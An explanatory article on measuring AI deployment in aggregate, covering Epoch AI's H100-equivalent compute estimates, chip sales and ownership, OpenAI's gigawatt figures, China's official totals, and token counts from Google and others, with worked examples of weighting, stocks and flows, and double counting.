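# Aggregate indicators of AI deployment: total compute, tokens, agents and actions

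## What a total of AI deployment is

Aggregate indicators of AI deployment are single figures that sum or average a quantity over many AI systems, users or firms. People use them to show how much AI is in use and how fast that is changing. The best known are the computing capacity installed in data centres, the number of tokens (fragments of text) that AI models process, the number of AI agents running at one time, and the number of actions those agents take. Each figure summarises some part of the deployment ecosystem, which includes all AI models in use, the hardware, platforms and tools through which people reach them, and the users and firms involved.

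Researchers already base large claims on such figures. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public statistics on AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, the energy demand of computing and shifts in the labour market to test the thesis that economic action is spreading from humans to software agents and machines. Its calculations are simple, such as growth rates and concentration ratios, and it does not estimate AI's effect on output or employment. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counts the software tools available to agents, which rose 36-fold, from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Neither set of figures can be derived from the other.

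### Models, agents and instances

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, images or predictions. During training, developers use large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights". (Below, "weight" means something else, except in the phrase "open-weight".) Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and most deployment consists of inference. A token is the unit of text or other data that a model takes in or puts out, often a piece of a word.

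A model is different from a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes and capabilities with a chat interface, web access and other software. A count of ChatGPT users therefore includes people whose requests go to different models.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools, such as a web browser or a computer's file system. The model plans a step, issues a tool call (a structured request that other software carries out), receives the result as new input, and plans again. An action is one of these steps, especially one that changes something outside the model. Sending an email does this, while looking up a timetable only brings in information.

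An instance is one running copy of a model or agent working on one stream of input. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, define it by a context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time) and the user who started it, so an instance is roughly one chat session. Regenerating an answer creates a new instance. An instance can also create others, as in their example of one that is told to run an influence campaign and starts many more, each aimed at a single person. They compare an instance to a particular Boeing 747, and its system to all aircraft of that type. Their definition leaves out memory that carries over between sessions, and a long memory blurs where one instance stops and the next begins. But it is precise enough to show that user accounts are a poor proxy for instances, since one account can have one instance behind it or thousands.

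Differences between models and their uses also affect every total. A large model, which has many parameters, usually needs more computation per token than a small one. A reasoning model produces intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before the final answer. Bengio and colleagues show the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. The non-reasoning system immediately answers that it is a sugar cube. The reasoning system tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the bean. Each exchange is one request, but the reasoning system takes more time and computing power.

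Chat use and agentic use differ in a similar way. In a chat, a person reads each reply and decides what to ask next, while an agent may repeat its loop many times on a single instruction. The last distinction is between open-weight and closed-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer has no record of its use. Closed-weight models run on machines that the developer or its partners control, so at least one of them has a record.

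### The four choices behind a figure

"Almost a billion people" use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to Bengio and colleagues. The figure is useful, but it leaves open whether each person used AI today, this week or once this year. Because the unit is a person, a programmer who keeps five agents busy all day counts as much as a pupil who asks one question. To define an aggregate indicator precisely, its maker has to specify the unit, coverage, period and weights.

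A total of AI deployment depends on what is counted as one unit. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build AI agents, reports user numbers for 35 deployed systems. Of these, 15 (42.9%) serve hundreds of users, and nine (25.7%) serve between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day. The small systems therefore outnumber the large ones in a count of deployments but make up very little of a count of users. If each of the 15 small systems had 500 users, together they would reach 7,500 people, and one system with a million daily users would reach about 133 times as many.

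Coverage is the part of real deployment that a total counts. The 177,000 tools in *How are AI agents used?* all connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside software, so the count excludes agents that work by other routes. Another gap is use inside AI companies, about which Bengio and colleagues say the public and policymakers know especially little.

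The period is the moment or stretch of time to which the figure refers. It is easy to get wrong because a cumulative total can never fall. For example, a tool's total downloads since launch remain at their peak even after everyone has stopped using it.

The weights fix how much each unit contributes. Suppose that deployment consists of n kinds of thing, such as tokens from small models and tokens from large ones. Write qᵢ for the quantity of kind i, and wᵢ for the weight that one unit of that kind receives. The general form of an aggregate indicator is then

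T = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ = Σ wᵢqᵢ.

A plain total is the case in which every wᵢ equals one. It looks like the absence of a choice, but it is a choice like any other, since it treats a unit of each kind as worth the same. Take 900 billion tokens from small models and 100 billion from large ones (invented figures). The plain total is 1,000 billion, and large models account for 10% of it. Now suppose that a large-model token takes ten times as much computation, and weight it accordingly:

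T = (1 × 900) + (10 × 100) = 1,900 billion small-model equivalents.

The large models' share is now 53%, although the deployment has not changed. The first figure is closer to the volume of text and the second tracks the load on the hardware more closely, so the better choice depends on the purpose.

Some indicators are weighted even though they aren't labeled that way. Analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which count each chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. A chip with twice the H100's performance gets a weight of two. *How are AI agents used?* reports the number of tools, which gives each tool a weight of one. It also reports the share of downloads that goes to tools that modify their environment. That share rose from 27% to 65% over the study period. It weights each tool by its downloads, so tools that nobody downloads don't affect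 it.

The same formula covers incomplete data and averages. Leaving a kind of deployment out of the data amounts to giving it a weight of zero, though this is seldom deliberate. An average is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. T can change when the mix of kinds of deployment shifts, even if every weight stays fixed.

### Stocks, flows and the chain from input to effect

Road transport, like AI deployment, can be measured by several totals, such as vehicles registered, miles driven or goods delivered. Suppose a region has 1,000 vans that each drive 60 miles and deliver one tonne a day. Hauliers then replace them with 400 lorries that each drive 100 miles and deliver five tonnes a day. Registrations fall by 60%, and daily miles fall by a third, from 60,000 to 40,000, but daily deliveries double from 1,000 tonnes to 2,000. Someone who looked only at registrations would conclude that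 road transport was in steep decline. The reverse can also happen if worse traffic and longer detours increase the number of vehicles and miles while deliveries stay the same.

Vehicles registered are a stock, an amount that exists at a moment. Miles driven and goods delivered are flows, amounts per period. In AI, chips installed are a stock and tokens per day are a flow. A stock changes only through flows into and out of it, so the number of chips installed at the end of a year equals the number at the start, plus those added, minus those retired. It is a mistake to treat a stock and a flow as rival measures of the same thing, but a ratio between them can be informative. *The Agentic Economy* includes a stock-flow ratio among its calculations.

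The number of agents running at once is also a stock, and it can be calculated from the flow of new runs. On average, it equals the rate at which people start agents multiplied by the average length of a run. If people start a million runs a day and each lasts fifteen minutes, about 10,400 agents are running at a typical moment. If each run lasts two hours instead, the number is about 83,000. A headline that agents had multiplied eightfold would be true of the number running at once, but people would be giving them the same number of jobs as before.

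Capacity differs from use. Suppose a data centre holds 1,000 chips, each able to produce 1,000 tokens a second with a particular model. Its capacity is 86.4 billion tokens a day, but if demand keeps the chips busy only 40% of the time, it produces about 35 billion. Switching to a larger model that runs at half the speed would halve the capacity in tokens but not the capacity in chips, because only the token figure depends on the choice of model.

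These measures can be ordered from inputs to effects. Chips are an input that makes a throughput of tokens possible. That throughput supports a population of running agents and other instances, and some of what those instances do has an effect outside the model, as an action or a completed task.

| Indicator | Place on the chain | Typical unit | Stock or flow | Capacity or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
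| Installed computing capacity | Input | H100-equivalents | Stock | Capacity |
| Tokens processed | Throughput | Tokens per day | Flow | Use |
| Running agents or instances | Population | Number at one moment | Stock | Use |
| Tools available to agents | Effect | Number of tools | Stock | Capacity |
| Actions taken | Effect | Tool calls per day | Flow | Use |
| Completed tasks | Effect | Tasks per month | Flow | Use |

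*How are AI agents used?* describes its subject as the "action space" of agents, meaning the set of actions they can take. That set is a form of capacity, as a stock of chips is. Tool downloads are closer to a measure of use, but one download may lead to a single tool call or to a million.

A ratio joins each stage to the next, and the ratios move. For actions and chips one can write

actions per day = chips × (tokens per day ÷ chips) × (actions per day ÷ tokens per day).

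This is true by definition, which makes it useful for checking claims. If the number of chips doubles in a year and the number of actions rises tenfold, the product of the two ratios must have risen fivefold. The cause could be better software, busier chips, smaller models, or a shift from chat to agents. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

### Who wants the totals

Forecasters mostly work from inputs, where the data are best. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) grade the signals that forecasters use. They rate trends in computing power and capital investment highest for robustness, and forecasts of economic impact lowest. Robustness here means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts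 a date. They note that computing power is necessary for capability but not sufficient, and they treat a technical capability, its deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages that may arrive years apart. They pointed to such a gap in early 2026, when investment was large and some workers had become more productive, but aggregate economic statistics did not show the effects.

Governments need different stages for different decisions. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour-market policy can respond to observed effects, such as displacement and wages, while security policy has to respond as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, before any deployment total has moved. They are wary of letting an indicator automatically trigger a fixed response, and recommend reading several imperfect signals together. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that identifiers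 attached to agents could supply summary statistics on how much they operate in high-risk settings. A national count of agents would not contain that information. Counting internet addresses would not work either, because an address may not reliably identify a single instance, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes.

Grid planners need to know how many chips will be installed at each location, how much power the chips will draw, and at what hours. A token total helps them little because the electricity used per token varies with the model and the hardware.

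Safety researchers often want a total broken down by use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a metric of how leading AI companies divide their computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations that a chip performs), among stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to outside customers. A company's total weights all of these equally. The paper proposes tracking internal inference, which includes the company's own coding and research agents, relative to the computation that serves customers. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if internal inference grows faster, AI may be doing more of the company's research. The companies probably have the data already, because they track computation closely to control costs and plan infrastructure, although sorting it by purpose would take work. Outsiders can make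 estimates from the companies' spending, but spending does not show in any detail how the chips are used.

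## Total computing capacity

The world's AI computing capacity is the combined performance of the chips used to train and run AI models. Chip companies rarely publish how many of these chips they sell, but they do publish their revenue. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in AI, therefore estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from financial data, and adds up the results.

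### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia is the largest seller, and its accounts are the most detailed. The company divides its data-centre revenue into Networking (the cables and switches that connect chips) and Compute (the chips, with some server parts, software and cloud services). Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. Epoch AI treats 95–99% of Compute revenue as hardware sales.

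Epoch AI then divides each quarter's revenue among Nvidia's products. Nvidia doesn't report this split consistently, but its executives reveal parts of it when they present quarterly earnings. Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. One quarter later it made up nearly 70% of Compute revenue. Where information is scarce, Epoch AI simplifies. For example, it sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, to zero, which in effect counts any L40 revenue as H100 revenue.

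Dividing a product's revenue by its average price gives the number of chips sold. Large buyers negotiate discounts, so the price has to come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by executives. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold four million Hopper chips (the H100 and its upgrade, the H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each.

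The last step converts chips to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which holds the results, weights each chip by its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion. "8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits, and "dense" means that the chip doesn't gain speed by skipping zeros.

The B300, a later Blackwell chip, can serve as an example. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI lists B300 sales of about $23.3 billion at an average price of $43,000. The chip's peak is about 5,000 trillion operations per second, or 2.53 times the H100's, so

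$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100e.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the price, for which Epoch AI considers anything from $38,000 to $49,000 plausible. With revenue held fixed, those prices give estimates of 1.55 million and 1.20 million H100e, respectively. The interval between them covers most of the published 90% range of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. It doesn't publish volumes, so they have to be estimated from its spending and the price of each chip. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and custom chips made up 65–70% of that, or $8–8.5 billion. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. TPUs had no market price, so Epoch AI estimates the cost of each version's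 silicon, memory and packaging, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates, which range from about 300,000 to 653,000 for 2025 production of Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910C. For Amazon, Epoch AI now relies on a company statement. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but a month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The error was large for Amazon but equaled less than 5% of the world total (about 0.7 million H100e), because Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the computing power.

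Most of the 90% ranges for a single chip and quarter extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. For several designers, Epoch AI produces the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values for all the uncertain inputs and recording the spread of results. Adding many estimates narrows the relative range if their errors are independent. But a wrong price for one chip shifts the estimates in the same direction for every quarter in which that chip was on sale, so those errors do not cancel.

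Huang's figures provide a check on the Nvidia estimates. He put sales outside China through October 2025 at four million Hoppers and three million Blackwells, while the model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only 2% in chips but by about 7% in H100e (10.7 million in the model against 11.6 million from Huang's figures), because the model has fewer Blackwells and each counts as 2.53 H100e. Huang's slide showed six million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

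### Growth since 2022

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. The figure left out the end of 2025 because Nvidia's latest accounts at the time ended on 26 October. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) included the rest of the year and put the total at about 20 million.

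The most quoted growth rate is 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI describes this as growth in total computing capacity, but it fitted the trend to the capacity sold each quarter. Quarterly sales add to the total and can grow at a different rate from it.

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. If no chips were retired, the stock began the year at about 6.7 million H100 equivalents and gained about 13.3 million. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, at about 33 million, the stock would reach 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. When sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows later and more gradually.

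Sales growth has slowed. According to a finding of 29 October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The rate of 3.3 is an average that includes that surge, so it no longer describes current growth. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

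Chip counts can grow at a different rate from computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100e because Google had moved to more powerful versions.

### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI aims to count chips from the point of delivery, so its total includes idle chips that are not yet installed in a data centre. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it started earning money from chips about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chip, for instance when a server manufacturer buys it first.

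If the total delay between a chip's sale and its operation is one quarter, the chips running at the end of December 2025 are those sold by the end of September. Epoch AI uses this delay to get from 20 million H100e sold to about 16 million in operation. A delay of two quarters would give about 12 million.

The gap is this wide because the stock is growing so fast. If the stock grows by a factor g each year and the delay is L years, then

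running capacity ≈ capacity sold ÷ g^L.

If a stock triples each year, a one-quarter delay between sale and installation means dividing by 3^0.25, or 1.32. This reduces 20 million to 15.2 million, close to the figure from the quarterly data. If the stock grew by 20% a year, the same delay would make a difference of less than 5%. A constant delay doesn't affect the growth rate, because it shifts the whole curve by one quarter. While the delay is shrinking, running capacity grows faster than sales, so faster installation may account for some of the increase in working chips during 2025.

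Counting sites directly would avoid assuming a delay. By September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and building permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. The sales figures still cover much more.

### How well the unit measures capacity

Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a chip's rating depends on the number format. Using 8-bit numbers usually has little effect on the ratios between chips, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of most chips. Poorly documented chips are an exception. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, at 0.26 H100e based on a reported 8-bit speed, but a reported 16-bit speed would make it about 0.35. Cambricon sold only about 110,000 of these chips in 2025, so the choice changes the world total by a negligible 10,000 H100e or so.

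The H100e measure doesn't account for memory, which is a bigger problem. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e. The B200 and the B300 both count as 2.53, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more, and Epoch AI itself assumes that customers pay 10–20% extra for it.

Google's TPU v6e, which is optimised for inference, counts as 0.93 H100e and costs Google about $4,100. The older v5p, aimed at training, counts as only 0.46 H100e but costs about $6,000. Google therefore pays around $4,400 per H100e for the v6e and $13,000 for the v5p. Epoch AI still assumes that production of the v5p continued well into 2025, because its much larger memory may suit some jobs better. If so, Google was paying for memory, which the H100e does not count.

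A chip that is good at training is not necessarily as good at inference. In training, a chip processes many tokens in parallel, so its arithmetic speed is often the limit. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. A single read can serve several users, but the chip still spends much of its time waiting for data. Large models also run across several chips, which have to exchange intermediate results. Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Using H100e to estimate how many agents the world's hardware could support would therefore seriously underestimate the growth.

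The stock also counts every chip sold since 2022, without subtracting retired ones. AI chips probably last between three and six years, so some of the oldest may already be out of service. The effect is small so far, because the quarterly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the 20 million at the end of 2025. Retirements will matter more if sales stop growing, because old chips will then make up a larger part of the stock.

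Epoch AI's total leaves out some chip designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably much weaker than an H100. Epoch AI estimates that the missing designers together account for under 10% of world capacity, based on fairly shallow research into most of them. The total also excludes gaming chips, laptops and phones. These add little computing power, but they can run small models, so the total is almost no guide to the AI that people run on their own devices.

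### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These five are the "hyperscalers", companies with very large fleets of data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest users of AI chips, but they rent nearly all of the hardware they use, so their share in a table of ownership would be close to zero.

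Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates AI chip use by five leading developers, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Capacity used (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
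| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running capacity if the installation delay is one quarter, and 51% if it is two. In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that these five developers probably used less than half of the total. The newer estimates clearly support that conclusion if the delay is one quarter, but if it is two, the share is about as likely to be above half as below.

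Much of the remainder has little to do with chatbots or agents. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggested that about half of Meta's AI computing went to recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google assigned about half of its capacity to its cloud business, which rents chips to other firms and also runs Google's own models for business customers. Smaller developers, open-weight language models, image generators and models for biology or robotics also use chips. All of this is AI deployment in a broad sense, but using the world stock as a measure of language-model use would overestimate that use.

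How much computing is attributed to each company depends partly on accounting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) excludes from OpenAI's total the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including it might raise that total by up to 25%. The documentation counts the equivalent computing at Anthropic's cloud partners in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. Capacity can also move between companies without changing the total stock. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e.

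### Gigawatts

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported gigawatts of electrical power, which Epoch AI converts into H100e by assuming that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched that of Nvidia's sales, shifted by an installation delay. The last column below is the third column divided by the second.

| End of year | Power (GW) | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
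|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Power grew 9.5-fold in two years, while computing capacity grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more operations per watt. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports 688 of them. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's standard rack needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. The same calculation gives about 340 H100e per megawatt for the A100, Nvidia's main chip before the H100. An estimate of computing capacity based on power alone, without the mix of chips, could therefore be off by a factor of more than three.

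Figures in gigawatts are also ambiguous, because they may refer to the maximum draw of the chips alone, of all the computing equipment, or of the whole facility including cooling. The January 2026 release put the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, counting the chips alone, and Epoch AI notes that a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts refers to all the computing equipment. If OpenAI meant whole facilities, its fleet at the end of 2025 would be just over 1 million H100e instead of 1.7 million.

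OpenAI's spending provides an independent check on the estimate based on power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates its rate of spending at the end of the year, divides by the market rental price of a chip, and gets 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power. Estimated growth during 2025 is therefore about 3.2-fold based on spending and 4.5-fold based on power.

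Companies disclose power more readily than chip counts, but it is a poor measure of growth in computing because it leaves out improvements in the chips.

### China's official figures

China's industry ministry publishes a national total. At the end of June 2026, the country had 2,185 exaFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, up 177% in a year, according to *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report by the state news agency Xinhua. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second.

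The report does not give the number format, and here the format matters a great deal. If the ministry counts 8-bit operations, the total equals

2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.1 million H100e.

If the figure counts 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs about half as many per second, it equals 2.2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, while 72% has gone to the United States. Applied to the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, China's share would be 2 million, and the world total grew further in early 2026. The 16-bit reading is therefore more plausible, although the two counts may cover different hardware. Smuggling could also cause a mismatch. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia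 recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which Epoch AI finds consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling changes national shares but not the world total, because Nvidia has already recorded the sale.

The growth rate is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on the number format, as long as the ministry used the same format in both years. Capacity rose by 177%, to 2.8 times its earlier level, which is close to the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity worldwide.

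### From capacity to use

Xinhua also reports that China's computing facilities had a utilisation rate of 71.4%. It does not specify whether this is the share of time that chips are busy or the share of their peak speed that they reach. If it is the share of time, and busy chips reach 40% (an invented figure) of their peak speed, the facilities would do about 29% of the work that their rated capacity implies, rather than 71.4%.

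The world stock in H100e is the sum of chips' peak speeds and does not account for utilisation. Indirect signs suggest that chips were in heavy demand in 2026, though they don't measure how busy the chips were. Epoch AI noted in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% during the first months of the year, and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

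The computing that goes into serving users depends on two shares as well as on the stock:

inference computing = capacity × utilisation × share used for inference.

If total capacity triples while utilisation rises from 50% to 60% and the inference share from 40% to 50%, inference computing grows 4.5-fold. If utilisation instead falls from 60% to 40% and the inference share from 50% to 40%, it grows only 1.6-fold. These percentages are hypothetical, but the real ones also change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used more of its computing for research than for inference in 2024, then divided it about evenly in 2025. Its inference computing must therefore have grown faster than its total computing. Growth in inference computing still does not show how many tokens, users or agents there are, because the computing used per token, user or agent also changes.

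Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the stock of computing, so its growth is good evidence that they expect to use more AI. The stock also limits how much large-scale AI can run at once with a given set of models and software. The limit is looser for any one developer, because its computing can grow faster than the world stock if it takes a larger share. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their computing can hardly grow faster than the world's chip supply.

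## Total tokens processed

Token totals are the most widely quoted measure of how much AI runs within the limits set by computing capacity. Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May 2026, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *I/O 2026* (2026). China's national total passed 140 trillion a day in late March, according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). "Token calls" is a literal translation from Chinese and means tokens, not calls.

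### What a token count adds together

The software around a language model sends it the user's question along with the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. The model reads all of this as input before it writes its output. A total can include four kinds of token, which require different amounts of computation.

| Kind of token | What it is | Work for the hardware |
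|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | Text that the model has not yet processed | A full calculation per token, with many tokens in parallel |
| Cached input | Text from an earlier request, for which the provider has stored the intermediate results | Mostly reading the stored results from memory |
| Visible output | The answer | A full calculation per token, one token after another |
| Hidden reasoning | Intermediate steps that the user doesn't see | The same as for visible output |

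As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 50 billion parameters performs roughly 100 billion operations for each token of fresh input or output. Output still takes more chip time than input because it requires repeated reads from memory.

Two requests that each add 10,500 tokens to the total can take different amounts of chip time. Suppose a chip can process 10,000 tokens of fresh input a second, or generate 2,000 tokens of output a second across all its users (invented figures). Summarising a 10,000-token document in 500 tokens takes 1.25 seconds of chip time, while answering a 500-token question with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and text takes just over 5 seconds.

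Some operators use separate groups of chips for reading input and writing output. Mooncake, a Chinese inference system that does this, handles 75% more user requests on the same hardware, according to the Yicai news item *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). A token total can therefore rise without new chips.

Cached input matters most for agents. Consider an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and computer code and takes 20 steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns another 500. The model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the software sends the whole growing text again each time. The input over all 20 steps is

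10,000 + 11,000 + … + 29,000 = 390,000 tokens,

and the output is 10,000, which makes 400,000 in total. Only 29,000 of the input tokens are new, and the other 361,000 can come from the cache. A provider that leaves out cached input would report 39,000 tokens for the same job, about a tenth as many. Pichai's announcements don't separate cached from fresh input, and press reports of China's total don't either.

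Images and audio can become tokens too. The model's software cuts an image into patches or a recording into short slices, and the developer decides how many tokens each one produces. Google's Nano Banana models had generated more than 50 billion images by May 2026, according to Pichai. If each image counted as 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), they would total 50 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of what Google processed in one month, so generated images would hardly affect the total. Video could affect it much more, because a few minutes can contain thousands of images.

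Models also differ in their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If a developer switches to a tokenizer that splits the same text into 20% more tokens, its total rises by 20% even though people use the model as before. A tokenizer built mainly from English text also tends to split Chinese into more tokens than one built for Chinese. A trillion tokens at Google may therefore be quite a different amount of text from a trillion tokens in China.

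### One request, several counts

Several companies can each correctly count the same token. For example, a programmer's coding tool might send a request of 10,000 tokens to a router, a service that forwards requests to different models. The router passes it to a cloud company, which runs the model on behalf of the model's developer. If the router, the cloud company and the developer all include the request in their published totals, the sum of those totals will include 30,000 tokens for this one request.

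This is a practical problem for anyone building a world total from company figures. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, lists several such figures. OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, handles about 3 trillion tokens a day. Google's models processed about 14 trillion a day in the last quarter of 2025 through APIs, which let outside software send requests directly to a model. OpenAI handled about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025, and Microsoft processed over 500 trillion in the first half of that year, or about 2.8 trillion a day.

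The four figures add up to about 28 trillion. But OpenRouter forwards requests to Google and OpenAI, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so this total probably includes some tokens twice. Google's and OpenAI's counts shouldn't overlap if each covers only the company's own models, and those two add up to about 23 trillion. The total without duplicates is therefore probably between 23 and 28 trillion, although the figures come from different months.

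Open-weight models cause the opposite error, because a total based on developers' records would miss the tokens that other companies process with those models. Counting each token once, at the company whose hardware runs the model, would avoid both errors, but nobody has published such a count for the whole world.

### Google's two series

Google's broader series covers tokens processed "across our surfaces", which seems to mean its own products and the models it offers developers. The figures for May of each year come from Pichai's speech at I/O, Google's annual developer conference. The two figures in between come from *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* (Pichai, 2025), his remarks to investors in Google's parent company.

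| Date | Tokens per month | Increase since the previous date | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 49-fold | 38% |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 2.0-fold | 43% |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 1.3-fold | 10% |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 2.5-fold | 14% |

The dates are approximate. Pichai said that Google had announced the 980 trillion figure in July, but The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* dates it to June. If the June date is right, the total doubled in one month and then grew by about 7% a month until October.

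Growth slowed sharply after the summer of 2025. At I/O, Pichai described the latest year's growth as sevenfold. The total roughly doubled in the first two months, which The Decoder attributes mainly to the introduction of reasoning models, and grew by a factor of 3.3 over the other ten. At that slower pace, it would grow about fourfold in a year. Extrapolating the sevenfold rate would treat a one-time jump as part of the trend.

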